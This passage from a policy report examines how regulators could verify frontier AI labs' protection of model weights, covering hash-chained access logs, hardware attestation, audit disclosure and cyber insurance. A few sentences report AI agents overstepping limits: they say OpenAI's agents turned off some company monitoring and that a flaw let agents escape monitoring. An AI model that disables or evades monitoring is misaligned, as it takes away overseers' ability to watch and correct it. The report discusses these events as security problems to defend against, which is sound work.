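These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal concerns tests of models, but the same advantages would apply to tests of labs' defenses. The main weakness is that many of the centers depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the labs. A center with a different sponsor would reduce this problem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes one for the Commerce Department and says it could recruit from the same pool of people as industry.

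A test of a lab's defenses could divide the work as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies describe a realistic attacker, including how many unknown software flaws and bribed employees it would have.
2. A regulator approves the description and chooses a cleared team from outside the agencies.
3. The team attacks the lab, which simulates the secret flaws at agreed points.
4. The team reports to the regulator and to the lab's own cleared staff.

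The NSA would not need to enter the lab's network or reveal its tools, which answers much of the concern about secret flaws and influence. But it could describe too weak an attacker, perhaps to spare a lab whose models it uses. Staff of the congressional intelligence committees, or another group with clearances, could check the description against what the agencies know about real attacks.

Finding enough people would be difficult. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government, which could supply some of them. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, its licensing rules for private verifiers could require them to have some staff with security clearances. Both routes would take time because most AI experts would first need background checks.

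## Access logs and hardware attestation as evidence

Audits, mock attacks and whistleblower reports depend on people whom a regulator must find, clear or believe. Computers can supply some evidence that requires less trust. A lab's servers can log each access to the model weights in a way that lets outsiders detect later changes to the log, and the servers' chips can sign reports about the software running on them. So far, companies have used these techniques mostly to secure websites and protect customers' data, not to prove that model weights are safe.

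### Chaining a log together

An ordinary log is weak evidence because the lab's administrators can edit it, as can an intruder who gains their powers. Suppose a log contains four accesses to a file of model weights:

| Entry | Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:14 | Server 12 | Loaded the file to run the model |
| 2 | Monday 16:40 | An engineer | Read the file for a test |
| 3 | Tuesday 02:17 | A contractor | Copied the file |
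| 4 | Tuesday 08:30 | Backup system | Checked the file |

The contractor has stolen the weights and wants to change "copied" to "checked" in entry 3 of the log. A cryptographic hash function can expose the change. It turns a record of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different records with the same hash.

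Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed using hashes to stop people from back-dating documents. One of their methods links the records in a chain, in which each new hash covers both the latest entry and the previous hash:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)
- h₄ = H(h₃, entry 4)

Changing entry 3 changes h₃, which changes h₄. A regulator that wrote down h₄ on Tuesday can ask for the log on Friday, recompute h₄ and see that it no longer matches the recorded value.

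Long hash chains are slow to check because linking an early entry to the latest hash means working through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach write in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving a chain of 80 million events contains a particular event might take 800 megabytes of data. Their tree-based method needed 3 kilobytes.

### From a chain to a tree

A Merkle tree hashes each entry separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The table shows what happens to the four-entry log when the contractor changes entry 3. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

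| Hash | Made from | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Entry 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| b | Entry 2 | e04a | e04a |
| c | Entry 3 | 19d3 | b82f |
| d | Entry 4 | 5a60 | 5a60 |
| e | a and b | c7f9 | c7f9 |
| f | c and d | 31be | 0d44 |
| Root | e and f | 9e12 | 64ab |

A regulator that holds only the root, 9e12, can check a single entry without seeing the others. To check entry 3, it needs the entry and hashes d and e from the lab. The regulator hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get f, and combines e with f to get the root. If the lab sends the altered entry, the regulator gets 64ab, which does not match the root it holds.

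The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so its length grows very slowly as entries are added. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) showed in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a tree cuts the work from *N* steps to about log₂ *N*. A proof therefore needs two hashes for four entries, about 20 for a million and about 30 for a billion. With SHA-256, a widely used function with 32-byte hashes, the proof for a million entries is about 640 bytes.

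The regulator can also check that a growing log still contains everything it used to. If the lab adds a fifth entry, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with the hash of entry 5. The lab sends that entry's hash, and the regulator combines it with the root it already holds to check the new root. For a log of *N* entries, such a consistency proof needs at most about log₂ *N* + 1 hashes, according to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling.

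### Why the root must leave the lab

If the lab keeps the only copy of the root, the contractor can change entry 3, recalculate c, f and the root, and leave a log whose hashes all match. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that auditors can't detect a rebuilt tree unless they have earlier roots to compare it with.

Sending a root to a regulator takes almost no money or effort and reveals nothing useful to an attacker, so a lab has little security reason to refuse. A root can even be public. Surety's *Our Technology* describes how the company prints a weekly summary hash in the New York Times. Bayer and colleagues had suggested newspapers because libraries in many places keep copies, which makes tampering very difficult.

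Weekly publication would be too slow for an AI lab, because anyone who controls the log can change an entry until the lab publishes the next root. A thief who controlled the log and copied the weights on Monday might have until Sunday to hide the theft, but would have less than a minute if the lab published a root every minute.

A dishonest lab could also keep two logs and show one to its regulator and the other to its auditor. The regulator and auditor can catch this by comparing the logs' root hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out that the operator would have to maintain the deception forever, because each outsider expects every later version of its log to include the entries it has already seen.

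### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already rely on this kind of log. A browser recognizes a genuine website by its certificate, a file signed by a certification authority. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates that could have helped them impersonate websites. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

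Certificate Transparency logs are fairly complete because certificate authorities have little reason to leave a certificate out. Chrome and Safari won't trust one that isn't logged, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*.

Even a complete log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certification authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address lookup service Cloudflare runs for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company didn't notice until September 2025, although Fina had put the certificates in public logs and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs. Cloudflare's system didn't raise alerts for certificates of this type, and the company had left some alerts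 off because there were too many. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

If a company that specializes in these logs can miss an entry about itself for 18 months, a regulator with a small staff could easily miss the contractor's copy at 02:17. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its address service don't require logged certificates, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs.

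An AI lab could ensure that anyone who uses the normal route to its weights leaves a log entry. It would encrypt the weights and have a separate key server release the decryption key only after adding the request to the log.

### What a log leaves out

A tamper-evident log shows that nobody has altered the recorded events since the root left the lab, but not that the lab recorded every event. Crosby and Wallach warn that insiders with high-level access may want to act without leaving a record. For instance, a thief who reads the weights directly from a server's memory may never create a log entry.

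An intruder might also turn off the logging, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the company's monitoring. A simple precaution is to have the logging system add a routine entry every minute, so that any gap is visible. This would reveal that someone had stopped the whole system, but not that someone had found a way around it.

The value of protecting a log therefore depends on how good the rest of the monitoring is:

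chance the log reveals a theft = chance of recording it × chance the record survives × chance someone notices the record

Suppose the log records 80 percent of thefts, thieves erase half of those records, and staff notice half of the rest. Staff then detect 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 percent of thefts through the log. If the lab sends the log's roots outside the lab and thieves can no longer erase anything unnoticed, the figure rises to about 40 percent. In the earlier example of a lab choosing between low and high effort, that would halve the fine needed to make high effort worthwhile, from $1.5 billion to $750 million. These numbers are illustrative, and a lab that records only 10 percent of thefts would gain much less.

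### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation provides a different kind of evidence, a signed statement from hardware about the software a distant machine is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for it, also known as RFC 9334. For a server that runs an AI model, the process might go as follows:

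1. When the server starts, permanent code in its hardware hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. It stores this hash, called a measurement, where the bootloader can't change it.
2. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the program that runs the model.
3. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a random number.
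4. The server's hardware signs the measurements and the random number with a secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
6. The verifier sends its conclusion to whoever needs to act on it.

An intruder who replaces the bootloader can't easily hide the change, because the hardware measures the new version before it runs. The random number stops the lab from sending an old report from before the software was changed.

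But Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may sign measurements long after producing them. If an intruder takes over a server that has been running for a month, a recently signed report based on its last startup could still show nothing wrong.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Who or what it might be at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server that runs the model |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the hardware's signing key |
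| Reference value provider | The organization that lists the hashes of approved software |
| Verifier | The service that checks the report |
| Relying party | The key server, or a regulator |

### Whom a regulator still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the lab's word with trust in several other parties, most obviously the chip maker. Someone who obtained the chip maker's signing keys could produce convincing reports about machines that don't exist. A regulator can't test for this itself, but a large chip maker has much more to lose from such a scandal than it could gain by helping one lab cheat.

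The list of approved software matters just as much, because a hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. If the lab writes the program and supplies its hash, a successful report shows only that the lab is running the program it listed. To establish that this program protects the weights, an outsider has to review the source code and check that it compiles to a program with the same hash.

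The outsider would also have to review every update, since even a small change produces a new hash. This would be a lot of work for the software that runs a frontier model, which changes often. It would be much less work for a key server, which can be a small program that rarely changes, so a regulator should start there.

Attestation also achieves little if a lab's administrators can give the decryption key to any machine they like. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any change to the release rules and logging each change. For more independence, an outside organization could hold part of the key, but a failure there might shut down the lab's products.

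### Weights that only attested machines can decrypt

Confidential computing can protect a model's weights while the model is running, whereas encrypting the stored file can't. The processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the cloud company's administrators. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a model needs this protection on its graphics processors (GPUs) as well as the main processor, since the weights pass through both.

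NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how to use attestation to control when model weights are decrypted. The developer supplies encrypted weights and a locked-down software package, which the server operator starts on approved hardware. Only after the hardware and software pass attestation does a key-release service send the key into the protected area, where the program decrypts the weights.

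This design would stop several realistic thefts. According to NVIDIA, it protects against an attacker taking unencrypted weights from a disk and against a host administrator reading a program's memory. It doesn't protect against flaws in the program that runs the model, so an attacker who found one might make an approved program send the weights out. Attestation would still correctly report that the program was genuine.

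Speed is no longer a strong objection to running models on attested hardware, at least on a small scale. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) tested a private chat system that ran a model inside an attested Nvidia H100 GPU, and found that the added delay was negligible for a sufficiently large model, such as one with 32 billion parameters. Frontier models are usually far larger and run on many processors, so the result is encouraging for frontier labs but doesn't establish that their delay would also be negligible.

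More seriously, an attestation report covers only the machines that produce it, so an auditor would still have to look for copies of the weights elsewhere.

### Who uses it

The best-known deployments protect customers' data. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple lists its server software in a public tamper-evident log, and outside researchers can inspect the software. A customer's phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log, so the phone plays the same role as a browser in Certificate Transparency. In November 2025 Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models.

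Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a version of its service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, it is meant to prevent both Cohere and the company that supplies the servers from reading a customer's questions and answers. An Intel service checks the attestation reports. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, customers can use the results as audit evidence because each one identifies the environment, the policy checked and the time. An auditor should treat the results as good evidence about that environment but as no evidence about Cohere's other systems.

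Anthropic has studied using the technology to protect model weights. In 2025 it wrote a research paper, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The paper presents the work as a way to improve the security of both Anthropic's weights and its users' data. It covers processors with built-in protection and ways to extend a main processor's protection to AI chips. The paper is evidence of serious interest, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic protects the weights of its Claude models this way.

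In *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the blogger perfectforward argues that systems built for privacy will also help labs reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. If a lab decrypts its weights only inside the protected area that processes customers' data, a thief has to defeat the same defenses that keep that data private. This is a good argument for the copies that serve customers, and commercial demand for privacy could therefore pay for some weight security. It doesn't apply to the copies that researchers use for training and experiments, because protecting customers' privacy gives a lab no reason to move those copies into the protected area.

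### When the attacker can touch the machine

In 2025 several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors and forge attestation reports. Both companies responded that they hadn't designed these products to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA also says its design doesn't address them.

These findings matter much more when the attacker is a state that can bribe a technician than when it is a criminal group working from another country, which would have to get into the data center first. The hardest case for a regulator is a lab that wants to deceive it, because the lab may own the building and the machines.

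Attestation is therefore more useful for showing that a cooperative lab has kept intruders out of its software than for catching a lab that cheats. To rely on it to catch cheating, a regulator would also need to control who can touch the servers, with guards, cameras and seals that it can inspect. Brundage and colleagues include hardware checks in AAL-4, their highest level of audit, for the same reason.

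### What remains to be built

Recent research has made more progress on testing models than on checking labs' defenses. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that runs standard tests on a model inside protected hardware. The auditor can confirm which model was tested without seeing its weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions. A similar system could let an auditor run a program over a lab's access logs and receive only the result, such as how many people had read the weights in a given month.

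Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make the two highest levels of audit feasible, and they want leading developers to try early versions with auditors. They also propose automated monitoring of a company's systems between audits. Signed logs and attestation reports would be useful for this monitoring because an auditor could check them every hour instead of once a year.

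No frontier developer appears to give a regulator the roots of its access logs. The logs need little new technology, because the methods for building them are decades old. But there is no rule about which accesses a lab must record, no one to receive the roots and no one to read the entries. Attesting every machine that holds weights is much harder, especially for training runs that use thousands of processors and software that changes every week.

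A regulator could start with the key server by asking the lab to encrypt its most capable model, log every release of the key and send out the log's root hash every minute. Testers could then try to read a harmless file, protected in the same way, by as many routes as they can find. If they read it by ten routes and the log contains seven entries, the lab has three unlogged routes to close.

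## Sharing audit findings without helping attackers

A report on those three unlogged routes could help a regulator judge how well the lab protects its weights, but it could also help a thief steal them. Better audits make this problem worse because the details that make a finding convincing, such as the server, the account and the missing update, are also the ones an intruder needs. If a regulator collects such reports from every lab, an attacker could find them all in one place.

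### The intrusion into CISA's chemical files

CISA learned in January 2024 how exposed such a collection can be. Under an antiterrorism program, high-risk chemical plants had to send CISA assessments of their weaknesses and plans for protecting their sites. CISA kept these files in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. They could include the location of a plant's security features, its alarms and barriers, and its cybersecurity controls, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*.

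Between 23 and 26 January an intruder broke into a device that connected the system to the outside world, installed a program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) warned that the intruder might have accessed material they had submitted between June 2007 and July 2023.

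CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any files or got beyond the first device. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where the intruder couldn't reach them. The case is good evidence that attackers can get into a regulator's systems, but not that anyone has used the plans against a plant. A regulator of AI labs would need at least the same encryption.

An AI regulator could also keep less information. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* notes that the chemical program had expired in July 2023. CISA was therefore still storing up to 16 years of security plans for a program that no longer existed. Once a lab has fixed a weakness, an AI regulator could delete the technical details and keep only the cause and the repair date, which it needs to spot repeated mistakes.

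CISA's letter is dated 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. New York will give AI developers 72 hours to report an incident. A law that requires labs to give a regulator details of their security weaknesses should set a similar deadline for the regulator to warn the labs if it loses control of that information.

### What attackers gain from a finding

The argument for secrecy assumes that findings help attackers, that the help lasts and that secrecy doesn't slow repairs.

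The more detailed a finding is, the more it can help an attacker. An attacker learns almost nothing from reading that a lab's staff sometimes fall for deceptive emails, because staff at most companies do, but learning that a former contractor's account still opens a particular server is nearly as useful as having the password. A foreign intelligence service that has already explored the network would learn less from the report than a criminal group would, but the report could still spare it a search that might set off alarms. Publishing only whether each lab passed or failed also carries some risk, because an attacker could compare ten labs and target the one that failed.

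Some findings also stay useful to attackers longer than others. Knowing that a lab is missing a software update doesn't help an attacker once the lab installs it. A building's layout can stay the same for decades, so some of the chemical plants' oldest plans may still have been accurate in 2024. AI labs change their computer systems often, so most technical findings about those systems should go out of date within months. Findings about people, such as who can approve access to the weights, may last longer.

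The weakest assumption behind keeping audit findings secret is that the lab will fix the flaws. A lab under no outside pressure can leave a known flaw unfixed, as the managers of one infrastructure organization did before CISA's red team exploited it. Secrecy can also prevent other companies with the same flaw from learning about it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that researchers often don't report flaws in AI systems, or tell only one of the affected developers.

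Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance each week of finding and using a secret flaw, rising to 5 percent once someone publishes it. The lab takes 40 weeks to repair the flaw, or 10 if someone presses it to act. If *p* is the weekly chance and *w* is the number of weeks until repair, the chance that attackers use the flaw before the lab repairs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ.

| How the regulator handles the finding | Weeks until repair | Chance that attackers use the flaw first |
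|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret, with no deadline | 40 | 33% |
| Publishes it at once | 10 | 40% |
| Keeps it secret, with a ten-week deadline | 10 | 10% |

In this example, indefinite secrecy is nearly as dangerous as immediate publication, and most of the benefit comes from the deadline. Software companies already face similar deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days before publishing the details.

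### Publishing a design and publishing a flaw

Much of what an audit covers is the design of a lab's defenses rather than flaws in them. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. By the same reasoning, a lab can announce that two people must approve every release of the key to its weights, because a rule that a thief could defeat just by reading about it would offer little protection anyway. But if one approver's account lacks a login check, publishing that flaw before the lab fixes it would help thieves.

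Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key, suits encryption better than organizations. Some defenses work partly because intruders don't know the details, such as how much outgoing data triggers an alarm. A lab can reasonably say that it has such an alarm and keep the threshold secret.

### Ways to limit who reads what

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
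|---|---|---|
| Tiered reports | The board reads everything, the regulator a redacted copy and the public a summary | The lab may remove what the regulator most needs |
| Reading on site | Officials read the full report at the lab and take no copy | They may struggle to prove later what it said |
| Delay until repair | The public eventually gets the details | The lab may put off the repair |
| Pass or fail statement | The public learns the result and what the auditors examined | A narrow pass looks like a comfortable one |

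In a tiered system, the regulator should see more than the lab wants to show it, because the lab's board already knows the most serious findings and may have decided to accept the risks. Officials could read the full report on site, which would avoid creating another collection of files for attackers to steal. They could keep a hash of the report to detect any later change to the text. They would still need a legal right to obtain the relevant pages if they decided to impose a fine.

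Waiting to publish flaws until they are fixed has worked on a small scale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, but only after OpenAI had fixed them. It also reported that CAISI's complete attack had succeeded about half the time. Publishing that number before the repair would have encouraged attackers, but afterwards it mainly helped readers judge how serious the flaws had been. This method depends on someone other than the lab confirming the repair.

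A pass or fail statement is much more useful if it sets out the limits of the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reports on AI evaluations that covers the evaluators' background, what they examined and how, their access and resources, their conflicts of interest, who reviewed the results, and when the results will go out of date. A security auditor could state that six testers started with one employee's login and spent 12 weeks trying to reach the weights of the lab's newest model, but failed. If they didn't test the cloud company's network, the auditor should state that too.

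The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should still withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Security audits probably need a more cautious default, because a larger share of their findings would directly help an attacker.

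### Legal protection from records requests

If a regulator keeps full audit reports, they need protection from disclosure under public-records laws, or an attacker could request them. American law offers two models for this.

The NRC protects details of nuclear plants' defenses as Safeguards Information. Reading it generally requires a work-related reason and a background check, and anyone who discloses it without permission can face civil or criminal penalties. The NRC can still use the information to enforce its rules.

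In 2002, Congress created a legal category called Protected Critical Infrastructure Information for details that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. This information is exempt from public-records laws, and officials can't use it for regulation or, without the company's consent, directly in a civil lawsuit. These protections make companies more willing to share warnings. But a lab could also hand over proof of its own negligence, knowing that no regulator could act on that submission. Officials could still use the same facts if they obtained them independently.

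Safeguards Information is the better model for compulsory audits because it restricts who can read a finding but not what the regulator can do about it. Neither model protects findings from hackers. CISA's chemical files had a similar legal status, but only the encryption obstructed the intruder.

### Redactions under the state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents, but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an attorney general could demand the redacted passages in a later investigation.

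New York's and Illinois's laws use the same template as California's, and none of the three appears to require anyone outside the developer to approve redactions before publication. This matters most in Illinois, where the attorney general receives the same redacted copy of the audit report as the public. The auditor, who wrote the full version, could certify that each redaction has a proper reason, but an auditor chosen by the developer may be reluctant to object.

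### The dispute over evaluators' reports

The three-week pilot at OpenAI shows how little the public may learn without such rules. OpenAI could redact even the broad public summary of METR and Redwood's 61-page report. CNA reports that the two nonprofits couldn't independently disclose those redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations. According to UA.News, the nonprofits said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, and they expected more openness in future.

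OpenAI had good reason to hide the details of a flaw that let AI agents escape monitoring, at least until it fixed the flaw. METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's patches, so they couldn't be sure that publishing the details was safe.

Earlier in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described a wider disagreement over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this. A month before, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

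The labs feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or pass them to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The pilot's terms were stricter.

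In a public letter, evaluators have set out their minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The labs' concern about trade secrets justifies removing particular facts from a report, but not a right to approve its conclusions. An evaluator can call a lab's monitoring inadequate without explaining how the lab trains its models. OpenAI's stated position is more consistent with this distinction than Anthropic's policy for new firms is. The difficult cases are those where a trade secret is also the main evidence of a risk.

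OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November partly resolve those cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

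These assessments cover how models behave rather than whether a thief could steal them, but a security auditor could adopt the same terms. The larger weakness is that the lab can control what assessors see, and an assessor can't flag the removal of information it never saw. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and selects the staff Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

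OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The point about standards is fair for a new practice, but a lab with something to hide could refuse to let assessors speak to other employees.

### Telling a security redaction from an embarrassing one

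Readers can judge a redaction by asking whether an attacker would act differently after reading the missing words. The subject alone doesn't show why a lab removed them, because an unfixed flaw is usually both dangerous and embarrassing. The name of a vulnerable server could change an attacker's plans, but the number of serious findings, the time each one stayed open and a manager's decision to postpone the repair mostly wouldn't. A lab that hides those details is probably protecting its reputation. The same is probably true if it keeps a passage secret long after an outsider has confirmed the repair, unless the passage also contains a trade secret.

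Evaluators can help by describing what they leave out of a published report. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato explained that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know much more than they would if the redactions were unexplained.

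A list of redactions can't show what an evaluator decided not to write. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that their judgment calls were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

To check a lab's redactions, a regulator could appoint a reviewer with a security clearance to read a random sample of the redacted passages at the lab. If a fifth of the redactions were unjustified, a sample of ten would include at least one unjustified redaction about 89 percent of the time. The reviewer could then publish how many redactions they rejected without revealing the text.

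## Cyber insurance as a check on security

Unlike most people who might check a lab's defenses, an insurer can lose a great deal of money if it misses a weakness, because it has promised to pay part of the cost of a breach. Policymakers have therefore long hoped that insurers would inspect companies' security and charge careless ones more. In practice, insurers verify much less than policymakers hoped, and the policies AI developers can buy in 2026 are poorly suited to covering the theft of model weights.

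### Why an insurer might watch

By itself, insurance makes the problem of hidden action worse. In the earlier example, high security effort saves a lab $40 million a year on average by cutting the chance of a $200 million theft from 30 to 10 percent. If an insurer covered the whole loss for a fixed premium, that effort would save the lab nothing, and the lab would have no financial reason to protect its weights.

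If the insurer could see the lab's effort, it would charge $60 million for low effort and $20 million for high effort, ignoring its own costs and profit. The lab would again save $40 million by working harder. In general:

premium saved by high effort = fall in the chance of theft × chance that a theft leads to a claim × payout

Even a perfectly informed insurer only restores the incentive to invest in security that the lab had without insurance, unless the policy also covers harm to other people that the lab would otherwise not pay for, or the lab had underestimated its own risk.

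*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. To encourage care, an insurer can make policyholders bear part of each loss, monitor their behavior, refuse coverage or refuse to pay a claim. Trout expects the effect to be strongest for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and markets do little to punish carelessness about those. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

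An insurer also has more reason to be strict than an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays. But the insurer cares only about losses that lead to claims, which excludes thefts that nobody notices.

### From questionnaire to claim

MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, describe how insurers assess a customer. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, published the study, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped fund it. A typical purchase goes as follows:

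1. The company answers a questionnaire about its business and its security, with extra questions about ransomware, the software criminals use to lock up a victim's files for ransom.
2. In many cases, the insurer scans the company's systems from the internet for known flaws.
3. The insurer requires certain controls, most often backups kept elsewhere and multifactor authentication (MFA), a login check that needs more than a password. It may refuse cover until the company has them or allow 30 to 60 days to add them.
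4. The insurer sets the premium, the most it will pay and the losses it excludes.
5. After a breach, the company makes a claim, and the insurer pays or disputes it.

The scan is the only evidence insurers routinely gather themselves before selling a policy, and it covers only internet-facing systems. Insurers generally can't check how a company has set up its internal controls. A scan of an AI lab might find an outdated login page, but it wouldn't reveal how many employees can copy the weights.

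Scans can still bring quick improvements. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that his company scanned all its customers after a serious flaw appeared in Microsoft's email software in 2021. Within a couple of weeks, it had cut the number of affected customers from 750 to five or six. This is the insurer's own account, but it is plausible because a phone call about a specific flaw is easy to act on. A frontier lab would probably have found such a flaw without its insurer.

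### When an answer is false

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees. The application required the chief executive to sign a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA), according to JD Supra. Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers then discovered that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its server or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's account of the allegations.

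Travelers sued on 6 July, saying it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, as Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports. It asked the court to cancel the policy and rule that it owed nothing. ICS agreed to the cancellation, and the case ended on 26 August, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. The court therefore did not decide whether ICS had misled Travelers.

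The threat of losing coverage gives companies a reason to answer insurers' questions truthfully. But Travelers learned about the gap only after the attack. A tester with a password could probably have found it quickly. An insurer can tolerate that delay because it can still refuse to pay. The delay would be much worse for a regulator, because canceling a lab's policy wouldn't recover stolen weights.

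Insurers may also hesitate to enforce their terms. Several told MacColl and colleagues that they would rather protect customer relationships and build market share. A frontier lab has far more bargaining power than a manufacturer with 150 employees, so it could probably negotiate softer terms.

### Whether insurers improve security

In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, and reviewed earlier studies. They concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". One of those studies found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas insurers filed with American regulators did not include security. Most security controls also cost far more than the discount they earned.

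Woods and Moore partly blamed competition. Brokers, who arrange policies for a commission, steered customers toward the insurers with the easiest applications. An insurer that asked hard questions could therefore lose business to one that didn't, much as a strict auditor can.

Ransomware changed the market soon afterwards. MacColl and colleagues found that heavy losses had made insurers much more demanding by 2021. *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place*, which drew on interviews and workshops with 96 professionals, also found that insurers had raised their standards, but that some organizations could no longer get viable cover.

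Insurers can require a security control without showing that it works. MacColl and colleagues said the effect of such requirements on the number and severity of attacks remained unknown, and an executive at one specialist insurer told them its data did not "categorically show" that MFA makes a big difference. Insurers also struggle to learn from their own claims because lawyers often restrict access to reports on the cause of a breach, in case someone uses them in a lawsuit.

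Opinions still differ on whether insurers improve their customers' security. The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, says evidence suggests that insurers influence it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) says most policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of a breach instead of preventing one. Both can be true, since an insurer may require MFA and still spend most of its effort on lawyers and recovery after an attack.

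#### Data from companies that sell insurance

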